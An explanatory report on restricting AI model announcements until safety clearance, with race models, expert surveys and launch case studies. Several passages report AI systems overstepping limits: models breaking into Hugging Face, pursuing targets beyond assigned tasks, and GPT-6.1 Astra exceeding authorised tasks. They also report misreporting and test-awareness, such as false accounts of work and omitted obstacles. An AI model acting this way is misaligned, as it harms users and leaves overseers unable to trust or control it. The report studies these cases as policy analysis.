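# Delaying the Public Announcement of a New AI System Until Safety Conditions Are Met

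## What counts as announcing an AI system, and what clearance means

A restriction on announcing new AI systems would limit what a developer may say publicly about a system before it meets set safety conditions. A restriction on release instead limits who may use the system. AI laws and bills have so far addressed release but not announcements. Drug makers, companies selling shares for the first time and manufacturers of radio devices have long faced limits on what they may say, show or offer before a regulator finishes its review. Whether AI developers should face similar limits depends partly on what happens between the end of a model's training and its launch, and on who decides that the model is ready.

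The systems covered here are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that build them include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The data, labour and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. A company that has spent that much has good reason to tell customers and investors about the result early.

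### From training to general release

AI development has several stages, which often overlap. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then post-train the model, alternating more targeted training with tests until it meets their specifications. They combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that catch harmful requests, and deploy the resulting system. Afterwards they monitor and update it.

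Developers usually deploy an AI system internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than customers will get, and the system may have access to the company's own code or the ability to start new training runs. A model can therefore do consequential work well before anyone outside the company hears of it.

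Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, gives dates for one such model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for risks that included cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

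On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the card and gave the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. This was a limited preview, meaning release to a small, chosen set of outside users before general availability. Users may have to pay for a limited preview. Anthropic called this one a "gated research preview" and set a price of $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, though it also committed $100 million in usage credits. General release, the last stage, came with a successor. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 on subscription plans with extra layers of precaution, while Claude Mythos 5 went initially to selected partners.

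### Where the public statements fall

Companies can talk about a model at any of these points, or even before training starts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Executives' remarks like this are the vaguest kind of announcement and the hardest to write a rule for.

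Benchmark results are more definite. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's coming model, Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also said OpenAI planned to make Astra available soon. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI declined to give a more specific time frame. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its *Safety overview* (2026). A waiting list goes further than a benchmark score because people are asked to commit to a product they cannot yet use, and a launch date goes further still because it commits the company. A company can also publish a system card without making the model generally available, as Anthropic first did with Mythos Preview.

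Other laws require companies to disclose some information about their AI systems. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new model, five weeks before Amodei's essay made the delay news. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about such matters, so a rule against announcing new systems would need an exception for these disclosures.

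An announcement is any public statement by a developer that a particular new system exists, what it can do, or when it will be available, so confidential briefings to governments and leaks by third parties do not count. Release means letting people outside the developer use the system, whether a few customers or everyone. "Deployment" is a poor substitute for either word. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed more than 20 legal texts for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use.

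Developers commonly announce AI systems without releasing them. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The result became public, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the model remained unreleased. Releasing a system without announcing it is rarer. The nearest example is Mythos Preview, which outside testers had before Anthropic presented it on 7 April, but it is a weak example because they were evaluating the model, not using it as customers. A clearer example would be a developer replacing the model behind an existing chatbot without telling anyone.

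An AI system can also cause harm without being announced or released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models that played a key role was unreleased, and OpenAI has never publicly named it and has since deactivated it. No rule about announcements would have prevented the break-in, nor would a rule that took effect only at release.

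### Who gives clearance, and for what

Clearance is the decision that the safety conditions are met, and today the developer usually makes it. OpenAI, for example, judges its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either produce working zero-day attacks of every severity against many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and OpenAI then decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

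OpenAI gave a sensible kind of evidence, though it set the conditions, ran the tests it cited and judged the results itself. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after bait targets outside its assigned task in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve disallowed requests in the jailbreak tests, leaving them for other layers of protection to catch. OpenAI did not say in that post what refusal rate would have counted as a failure.

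Developers sometimes withhold clearance from their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic imposed several restrictions at once. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly presented as a delay to a model's release. The pause on general release was a separate measure, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and was to last until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

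Clearance is always for a stated next step, and a model may be fit for one step but not another. The conditions may concern the security of the company's computers before training, monitoring before internal use, and the strength of safeguards against misuse before general release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. A rule that delays announcements "until clearance" has to specify which step the clearance is for.

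techtrenches.dev objects to self-clearance on the grounds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The alternatives are a government body or a licensed auditor. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models in the United States before release, and considers both options. A government centre would have easier access to classified information, but it might be slow, and a White House could pressure it. Private auditors might keep pace with the industry, but the companies they audit would pay them. Sexton's vetting requirement would apply only to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,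 Amodei (2026) includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Mathur reports that Amodei's scheme would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release.

Neither arrangement is working properly. The American testing centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. This matters more for a rule on announcements than for one on release. If a company must stay quiet until a body that publishes nothing has cleared its model, the public cannot tell whether a model has failed, is waiting for clearance, or does not exist.

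### Four strengths of restriction

An announcement restriction limits what a developer may say publicly about a product before clearance. It can range from a ban on public statements to a required label. The table applies four versions to OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra, assuming that an outside body had yet to clear the model. This assumption is necessary because OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so if the company cleared its own models, none of the four restrictions would have affected the post.

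| Restriction before clearance | What the developer may not do | Effect on the post of 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Full silence | Say that the system exists, what it can do or when it will come | OpenAI could publish none of it |
| Ban on offers and safety claims | Invite customers, take orders or call the system safe | The benchmark results stay; the judgement that the safeguards suffice goes, and so perhaps do the plans for access |
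| Ban on naming a date | Give a launch date or period | Everything stays, except perhaps the word "soon" |
| Required notice | Leave out a statement that the system is not cleared | Everything stays, with the notice added |

Neither of the two middle versions covers everything the other does. A ban on offers would not cover a date, and a developer under a ban on dates could still praise its safeguards. The amount of speech a rule removes is also a poor measure of how much good it does. A ban on dates removes only a few words, but those words put the testers under a deadline. Which version would suit AI depends on how each has worked elsewhere.

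### The arguments for and against

The first argument for restricting announcements concerns competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. An early announcement may intensify that race by showing rivals that they are behind and giving them a reason to hurry.

Announcing a release date can also put pressure on testing. Once a company has told customers when a model will arrive, a bad test result in the last week costs it money and damages its reputation, and its staff know this. The pressure may be greater at a publicly traded company, which Anthropic has been since 19 November 2026.

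Announcing that a model can do something dangerous also tells attackers and rival developers that it can be done, even if the announcement contains no instructions. For example, before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that the model had built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

One argument against a restriction is that the same disclosure can serve as a warning. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was saying so to be transparent with the public and the security community. This gave network defenders almost four weeks' notice before the release.

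Early statements also invite scrutiny. Kwon and Casper observe that systems in internal use produce none of the signals that products on the market do, such as user reports and press coverage, so outsiders learn only what companies choose to disclose. Full silence would remove that source of information, unless the developer had to report privately to a regulator instead.

An announcement is also speech, so a law that stops a company from making true statements about its own work needs a different justification from a law that stops it from selling a product. In the United States, the company could challenge a ban on such statements under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

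## GPT-4 and the forecast that a quieter launch would slow the race

Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4 language model in March 2023, it asked a group of forecasters whether a different kind of launch would put less pressure on competitors to move faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the exercise in one paragraph. This seems to be the only forecast a leading developer has published of how its own publicity would affect the race.

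OpenAI was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that competition leads companies to lower their safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings forward the arrival of more powerful AI. The forecasters predicted how changes to the launch's timing, the communications strategy and the way OpenAI would sell access would affect concrete indicators of this risk. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

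OpenAI chose the forecasters for their track record in forecasting competitions. Such people are good at estimating the probability of events, but they may know little about how AI companies make decisions. OpenAI did not publish how many forecasters there were, which indicators they predicted or what probabilities they gave. Readers therefore can't tell how much a quieter launch would have reduced the risk, or whether it would have mattered more than the delay. The card gives no result for the commercial terms. OpenAI called its approach to such forecasts "still experimental". Because it launched the model without the extra six months, nobody can check what the delay would have done.

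Copies of the text differ on how long OpenAI had already waited. One gives six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, and another gives eight. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and according to a footnote in the six-month version, some safety work began earlier. Both figures may be defensible, depending on what counts as safety work. If six is right, the forecasters were considering a wait twice as long as the actual one.

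The forecast also concerned publicity around a launch, when customers were about to get the model anyway. A restriction on announcements would apply earlier, so the forecast is only indirect evidence for such a restriction.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released at launch, leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. It reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Keeping the method secret makes a model harder to copy, but rivals can still see from the scores how far behind they are.

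### ChatGPT's quiet launch and Claude's delay

OpenAI qualified the forecast, saying it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet communications may do little to limit acceleration, particularly when a product gives people new abilities that they can easily use. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI launched it with little publicity in November 2022, as a "research preview", and it became a huge success.

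*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines this episode as a problem of credibility. It focuses on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. Its case study on language models treats the GPT-4 system card as a signal that OpenAI took safety seriously. Researchers liked the card, but it did less to persuade a wider audience because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. That release had made rival companies feel an urgent need to catch up, and some sped up their safety reviews. Google, for example, set up a fast track for approving products.

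If OpenAI had said even less about ChatGPT, users would still have shown it to each other, so a rule about announcements would have made almost no difference. A rule about releases might also have missed it, since a regulator that reviewed only new models could have approved ChatGPT without a review. The new part was a chat window that anyone could use. Other OpenAI customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which is presumably why OpenAI did not publish the kind of safety testing it later published for GPT-4.

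In a separate evaluation, OpenAI similarly found that GPT-4 would most likely affect international competition by increasing demand for rival products abroad. Such demand comes mainly from people using a product or watching others use it, although a striking demonstration can create some in advance.

Anthropic, by contrast, had a working version of the first Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the market. The CSET brief presents this delay as a more successful signal than the system card. This is fair because holding back a finished product means giving up revenue and attention, whereas a company can publish a safety report without delaying its launch.

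It is less clear that the delay slowed anyone down. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint held back the race by a few months at most. Some also suspect, though it is unconfirmed, that people at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was before ChatGPT came out. If so, gossip had the same effect a public announcement would have had, and a restriction on announcements would not have prevented it.

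Claude's delay also shows a drawback of full silence, which is that a decision to withhold a model cannot reassure a rival that does not know the model exists. CSET's list of costly signals includes public commitments to test and evaluate models, which work because an audience can hold the company to them. A developer bound to full silence could not say that it had a powerful model and would withhold it until the tests were done.

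### A race with numbers

Why would knowing about a rival's progress make a developer less careful? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, answer with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get there sooner by skimping on safety. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
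- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

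Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of them.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

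If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, 0.3. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting precautions and still have some chance of success. At 0.3, the runner-up would have to abandon all safety to draw level, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

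Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. When these are public, the leader sees that it is far ahead and takes every precaution. When they are private, the leader worries that its rival might be close behind and chooses a safety level of only 0.6. Making capabilities public therefore makes a race safer when one developer is far ahead, though it makes a close race more dangerous.

The table gives the chance of disaster for these pairs, followed by the average when capabilities are random. e = 1 and µ = 2 in every row but the last.

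| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| Two teams, capabilities 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Two teams, average | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, average | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, average, e = 0.5 and µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when developers don't know any team's capability, including their own, but a rule about announcements cannot produce that ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. A developer that has run its model through benchmarks knows a good deal about its own capability. Delaying an announcement can only keep that knowledge from others, which moves the race from public information to private information, where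 each developer knows only its own capability.

With two bitter rivals, that move lowers the average risk from 42% to 33%, but with less enmity and a smaller role for skill, it raises the risk from 42% to 56%. With five teams it makes almost no difference. The model therefore gives only weak support for keeping companies quiet, and the support is weakest when there are several.

The number of teams matters more. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public. An announcement could do more harm by persuading new companies and investors to join the race than by informing the companies already in it. The model cannot show this directly because it fixes the number of teams from the start.

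### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety, but now the better performer only has a better chance. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

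e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose one state leads by 0.2. It wins about 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

The effect of publicity depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead affects who wins. If a small lead matters little, a state gains little by cutting safety, even against a close rival. Publicity then does more good than harm, because states that are far apart learn this and feel less pressure to race. If a small lead settles the race, close rivals abandon their precautions. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and riskier when it is above.

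They suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high in the final stages or in a well-established field. On this account, a developer should talk freely about early research and become more guarded as a powerful system gets close. American, German and Soviet nuclear physicists did roughly this, publishing important results on fission until the prospect of a bomb became more real.

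Whether AI is now a decisive race depends on what winning means. In the ordinary market, a small lead matters little, because customers can buy from several developers at once and a company that launches a month late can still sell its model. But if the first company with a sufficiently capable model could use it to speed up its own research and leave everyone else behind, a small lead would matter a great deal, and the case for silence would be much stronger. Nobody has measured m for AI, and people who disagree about announcements may really be disagreeing about how decisive the race is.

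Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States was close behind. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but after this public demonstration he gave it priority, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later.

During the Cold War missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States, which already feared that it was behind, built up its missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

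These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test it. The paper gives one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and different examples might have suggested something else. Still, the missile case suggests a problem with a rule of full silence, which leaves room for rumours and exaggerated fears that a result checked by an outside body could correct. If the worry is a false impression of who is ahead, requiring developers to have their claims verified would make more sense than forbidding them to speak.

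In their basic form, both models also assume that only the winner's precautions matter. This assumption fits AI poorly, since a developer in third place can also build a harmful system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run risky tests too, the danger rises whether capabilities are public or private, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

More seriously, both models omit the effect of an announcement on how much anyone spends. In them, a company that learns it is behind can only cut safety or accept that it will probably lose. It cannot raise more money, hire more people or buy more chips. Those responses are a large part of what OpenAI meant by acceleration, and were probably a large part of the response to ChatGPT, so the models may understate the harm that publicity does. Their percentages are useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the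 risk, but they are not estimates for real companies.

### What experts thought about hype

A few weeks after GPT-4's launch, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what AI labs should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 92 people they invited from labs, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks.

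One of the 50 proposals was that labs should avoid releasing powerful models in ways likely to create hype about AGI, for instance by overstating results or announcing them in attention-grabbing ways. All 51 respondents answered, and 86% agreed while only one person disagreed. Support was broad but lukewarm, with 53% agreeing "somewhat" and 33% "strongly". On a scale from −2 to 2, the proposal averaged 1.18, compared with 1.39 for the whole list and 1.90 for assessing risks before deployment.

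The respondents were hand-picked, and about half worked at the labs. Lab staff were at least as keen as the academics to avoid hype, which is mildly reassuring because their employers made the announcements. But the question was about the tone of a release, so someone could fully agree with it and still oppose a law against saying that a model exists.

Other answers suggest that many of them would have opposed such a law. Of the 37 people who answered the question, 86% wanted labs to publish the results of their internal risk assessments, unless this would reveal proprietary information or create significant risks itself. Schuett and colleagues also list proposals that respondents added. One was to demonstrate a model's capabilities to policymakers and the public before deployment. Another was to tell other labs about training plans and computing power, so that nobody would misjudge how far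 ahead a competitor was. The missile race showed the danger of such misjudgments, which is a reason for labs to disclose this information.

Far fewer experts, 42%, agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, and this proposal had the lowest average score of the 50. The experts were not asked why, but some may have feared a race, and others may have thought that a company owes its competitors nothing.

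All of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, when far fewer people used these systems and much less money depended on them. No developer appears to have published a similar forecast since. The newer evidence is mostly testimony, such as Amodei's 2026 warning about a race to the bottom. As the head of one of the competing companies, he is well placed to describe the pressure on his own company, but he cannot know what his rivals would have done without a particular announcement.

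Recent launches are also hard to learn from because the announcement and the release often come close together. OpenAI released Astra two days after publishing its benchmark scores. If a competitor brought forward its own model that week, an outsider could not easily tell whether it was reacting to the scores, reacting to the product, following a plan made months before, or trying to meet a launch date it had already promised.

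## AI launch dates announced before testing was finished

If a company has promised customers a launch date, safety testing might become a formality, because acting on a bad result would mean disappointing them. But an internal deadline can put testers under the same pressure, and a rule about public announcements would not remove it. So it matters who knew the date and when. Most of the evidence is about four OpenAI models.

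### GPT-4o's single week of tests

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, and its leaders had set a launch date in May. Three people told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could meet that date. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun.

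OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised to allow more time in future. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

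"Formality" is too strong a word for the tests, because the fallback plan meant they could still have changed which model customers got, even if they were unlikely to change the launch date. But the team had also warned the advisers who review the results that there would be little time to analyse them, so the need for the fallback could have been missed.

The public did not know the date during most of this. On 10 May OpenAI said it would show some updates to ChatGPT and GPT-4 three days later, without naming the new model. The event took place the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. If OpenAI's leaders wanted to present before Google did, they would have wanted to even without a public promise.

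OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch, and rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. By OpenAI's own account, the hurried tests had missed nothing that should have stopped the launch, but outsiders had no full report to check until the card came out.

OpenAI kept to its private deadline for launching GPT-4o, but it released one feature later than it had publicly promised. At the launch it said that a more natural voice mode would reach some paying users within weeks. On 25 June it postponed this by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. The first users got the voice mode on 30 July.

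### The o3 preview

OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems at length before answering, on 20 December 2024. It published test scores and invited outside safety researchers to apply by 10 January for early access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a smaller version, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January and the full model shortly afterwards.

OpenAI released the smaller model on 31 January. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that outside safety researchers had tested it and that OpenAI had settled on a final version. The full model took much longer, but Altman attributed this to product plans. In February he said that OpenAI would fold o3 into GPT-5 and not sell it separately. On 4 April he reversed this and promised o3 in "a couple of weeks". It came out on 16 April.

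OpenAI released a different model to customers from the one it had shown in December. The table compares OpenAI's December scores with those of the released model. The benchmarks are ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and AIME (problems from a school mathematics competition).

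| Test | Announced, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power | 53% at the medium setting |
| FrontierMath | about 25% | about 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, measured the first April score. It reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for products and using less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the FrontierMath score on a newer and larger set of problems, so the different questions may explain some of that gap. The other April scores come from OpenAI.

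Nothing suggests that the December scores were false, but rivals and investors spent four months reacting to a version of the system that OpenAI never sold. Announcements may speed up a race by showing competitors how far behind they are, and this one exaggerated the gap.

Some outside testers had little time with o3 despite the long notice. On 11 April the Financial Times reported that some had less than a week for safety checks before the planned release. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It thought more effort might have improved the model's performance.

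Here the rush did coincide with a rough public date, since Altman had already promised o3 within a couple of weeks. Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that promising a launch date reduces the time for testing. The support is still weak, because OpenAI presumably also had an internal schedule for April, and nobody has shown that the testers would have had more time without Altman's promise.

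A ban on announcing o3 in December would also have stopped OpenAI from openly inviting safety researchers to test it. The company could have approached researchers privately, but then it would have chosen from people it already knew.

### The postponed open-weight model

On 31 March 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty model from ChatGPT, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

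People expected OpenAI's open-source model in early summer. On 10 June Sam Altman moved it to later in the summer, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. He did not mention safety. A month later he announced another delay, which PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) describes as the second. This time he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

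OpenAI released the model, in two sizes, on 5 August, along with a paper by Wallace and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. It was still less capable in these areas than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology it was slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. It is unclear how much of this work took place during the July delay.

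Neither delay clearly broke a public promise. In March Altman had promised the model only "in the coming months", and in July OpenAI was still officially saying "later this summer". The Verge had reported, from its own sources, that the model might arrive the following week, but Altman confirmed that plan only when he cancelled it. The August release came within the period he had promised in June. The case therefore shows that OpenAI could move an internal release date to allow for safety tests when its public timetable left room.

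Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. On the same day as Altman's post, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2. Aidan Clark, who led the work on OpenAI's model, called that model's abilities phenomenal but said the company wanted to be proud of it in every respect. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was spent on safety and how much on catching up.

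### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in testing and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points. She also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

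OpenAI does not appear to have announced the October date. It confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal reported it on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). News reports describe the October release as planned but cite no earlier public promise. Most people learned of the date and its cancellation together, so the case cannot show how OpenAI would have treated a date that customers were counting on.

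OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can let safety tests override a launch plan even when it has commercial reasons to go ahead. OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, where it had unveiled products in the past. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day the news broke, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that week. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

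OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release to nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day as the model, a clear improvement on GPT-4o, whose system card came three months after the model.

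The results in the card were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The comparison is with the released GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. The remaining fault may have been minor, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, so outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI changed the standard.

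Jain's explanation is an argument against a rule of full silence. Such a rule would have prevented OpenAI from confirming that GPT-6.1 Astra existed or telling other developers and customers what had gone wrong with it. A ban only on naming dates would have let her explain the faults.

### Why companies announce early

A company that announces a product early gives its rivals time to respond and looks foolish if the product arrives late or disappoints, so it must expect some benefit in return. One possibility is that customers will wait for its product instead of buying a competitor's.

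In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed products that become more valuable as more people use them, such as telephones or computer systems that share software. The first product on the market builds a group of users, its "installed base". A better but incompatible product may then fail because nobody wants to be its first user.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an announcement can change the outcome. Ten customers arrive each month, and each permanently chooses one product. A product's value to a new customer is its quality plus one point for every existing user. The old product has a quality of 20, and a new one with a quality of 60 will arrive after six months.

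If nobody knows that the new product is coming, the old one has 60 users when the new one arrives. The next customer compares 20 + 60 = 80 for the old product with 60 + 0 = 60 for the new one and chooses the old one, as does every later customer.

Suppose the company announces the new product two months ahead, and the 20 customers who arrive in those months decide to wait. The old product has only 40 users when the new one launches, so it is worth 20 + 40 = 60. The new one starts with the 20 who waited and is worth 60 + 20 = 80. Later customers choose the new product, and the old one stops growing. In Farrell and Saloner's full model, customers also think ahead about what others will choose, but an announcement can still shift the market to the new product.

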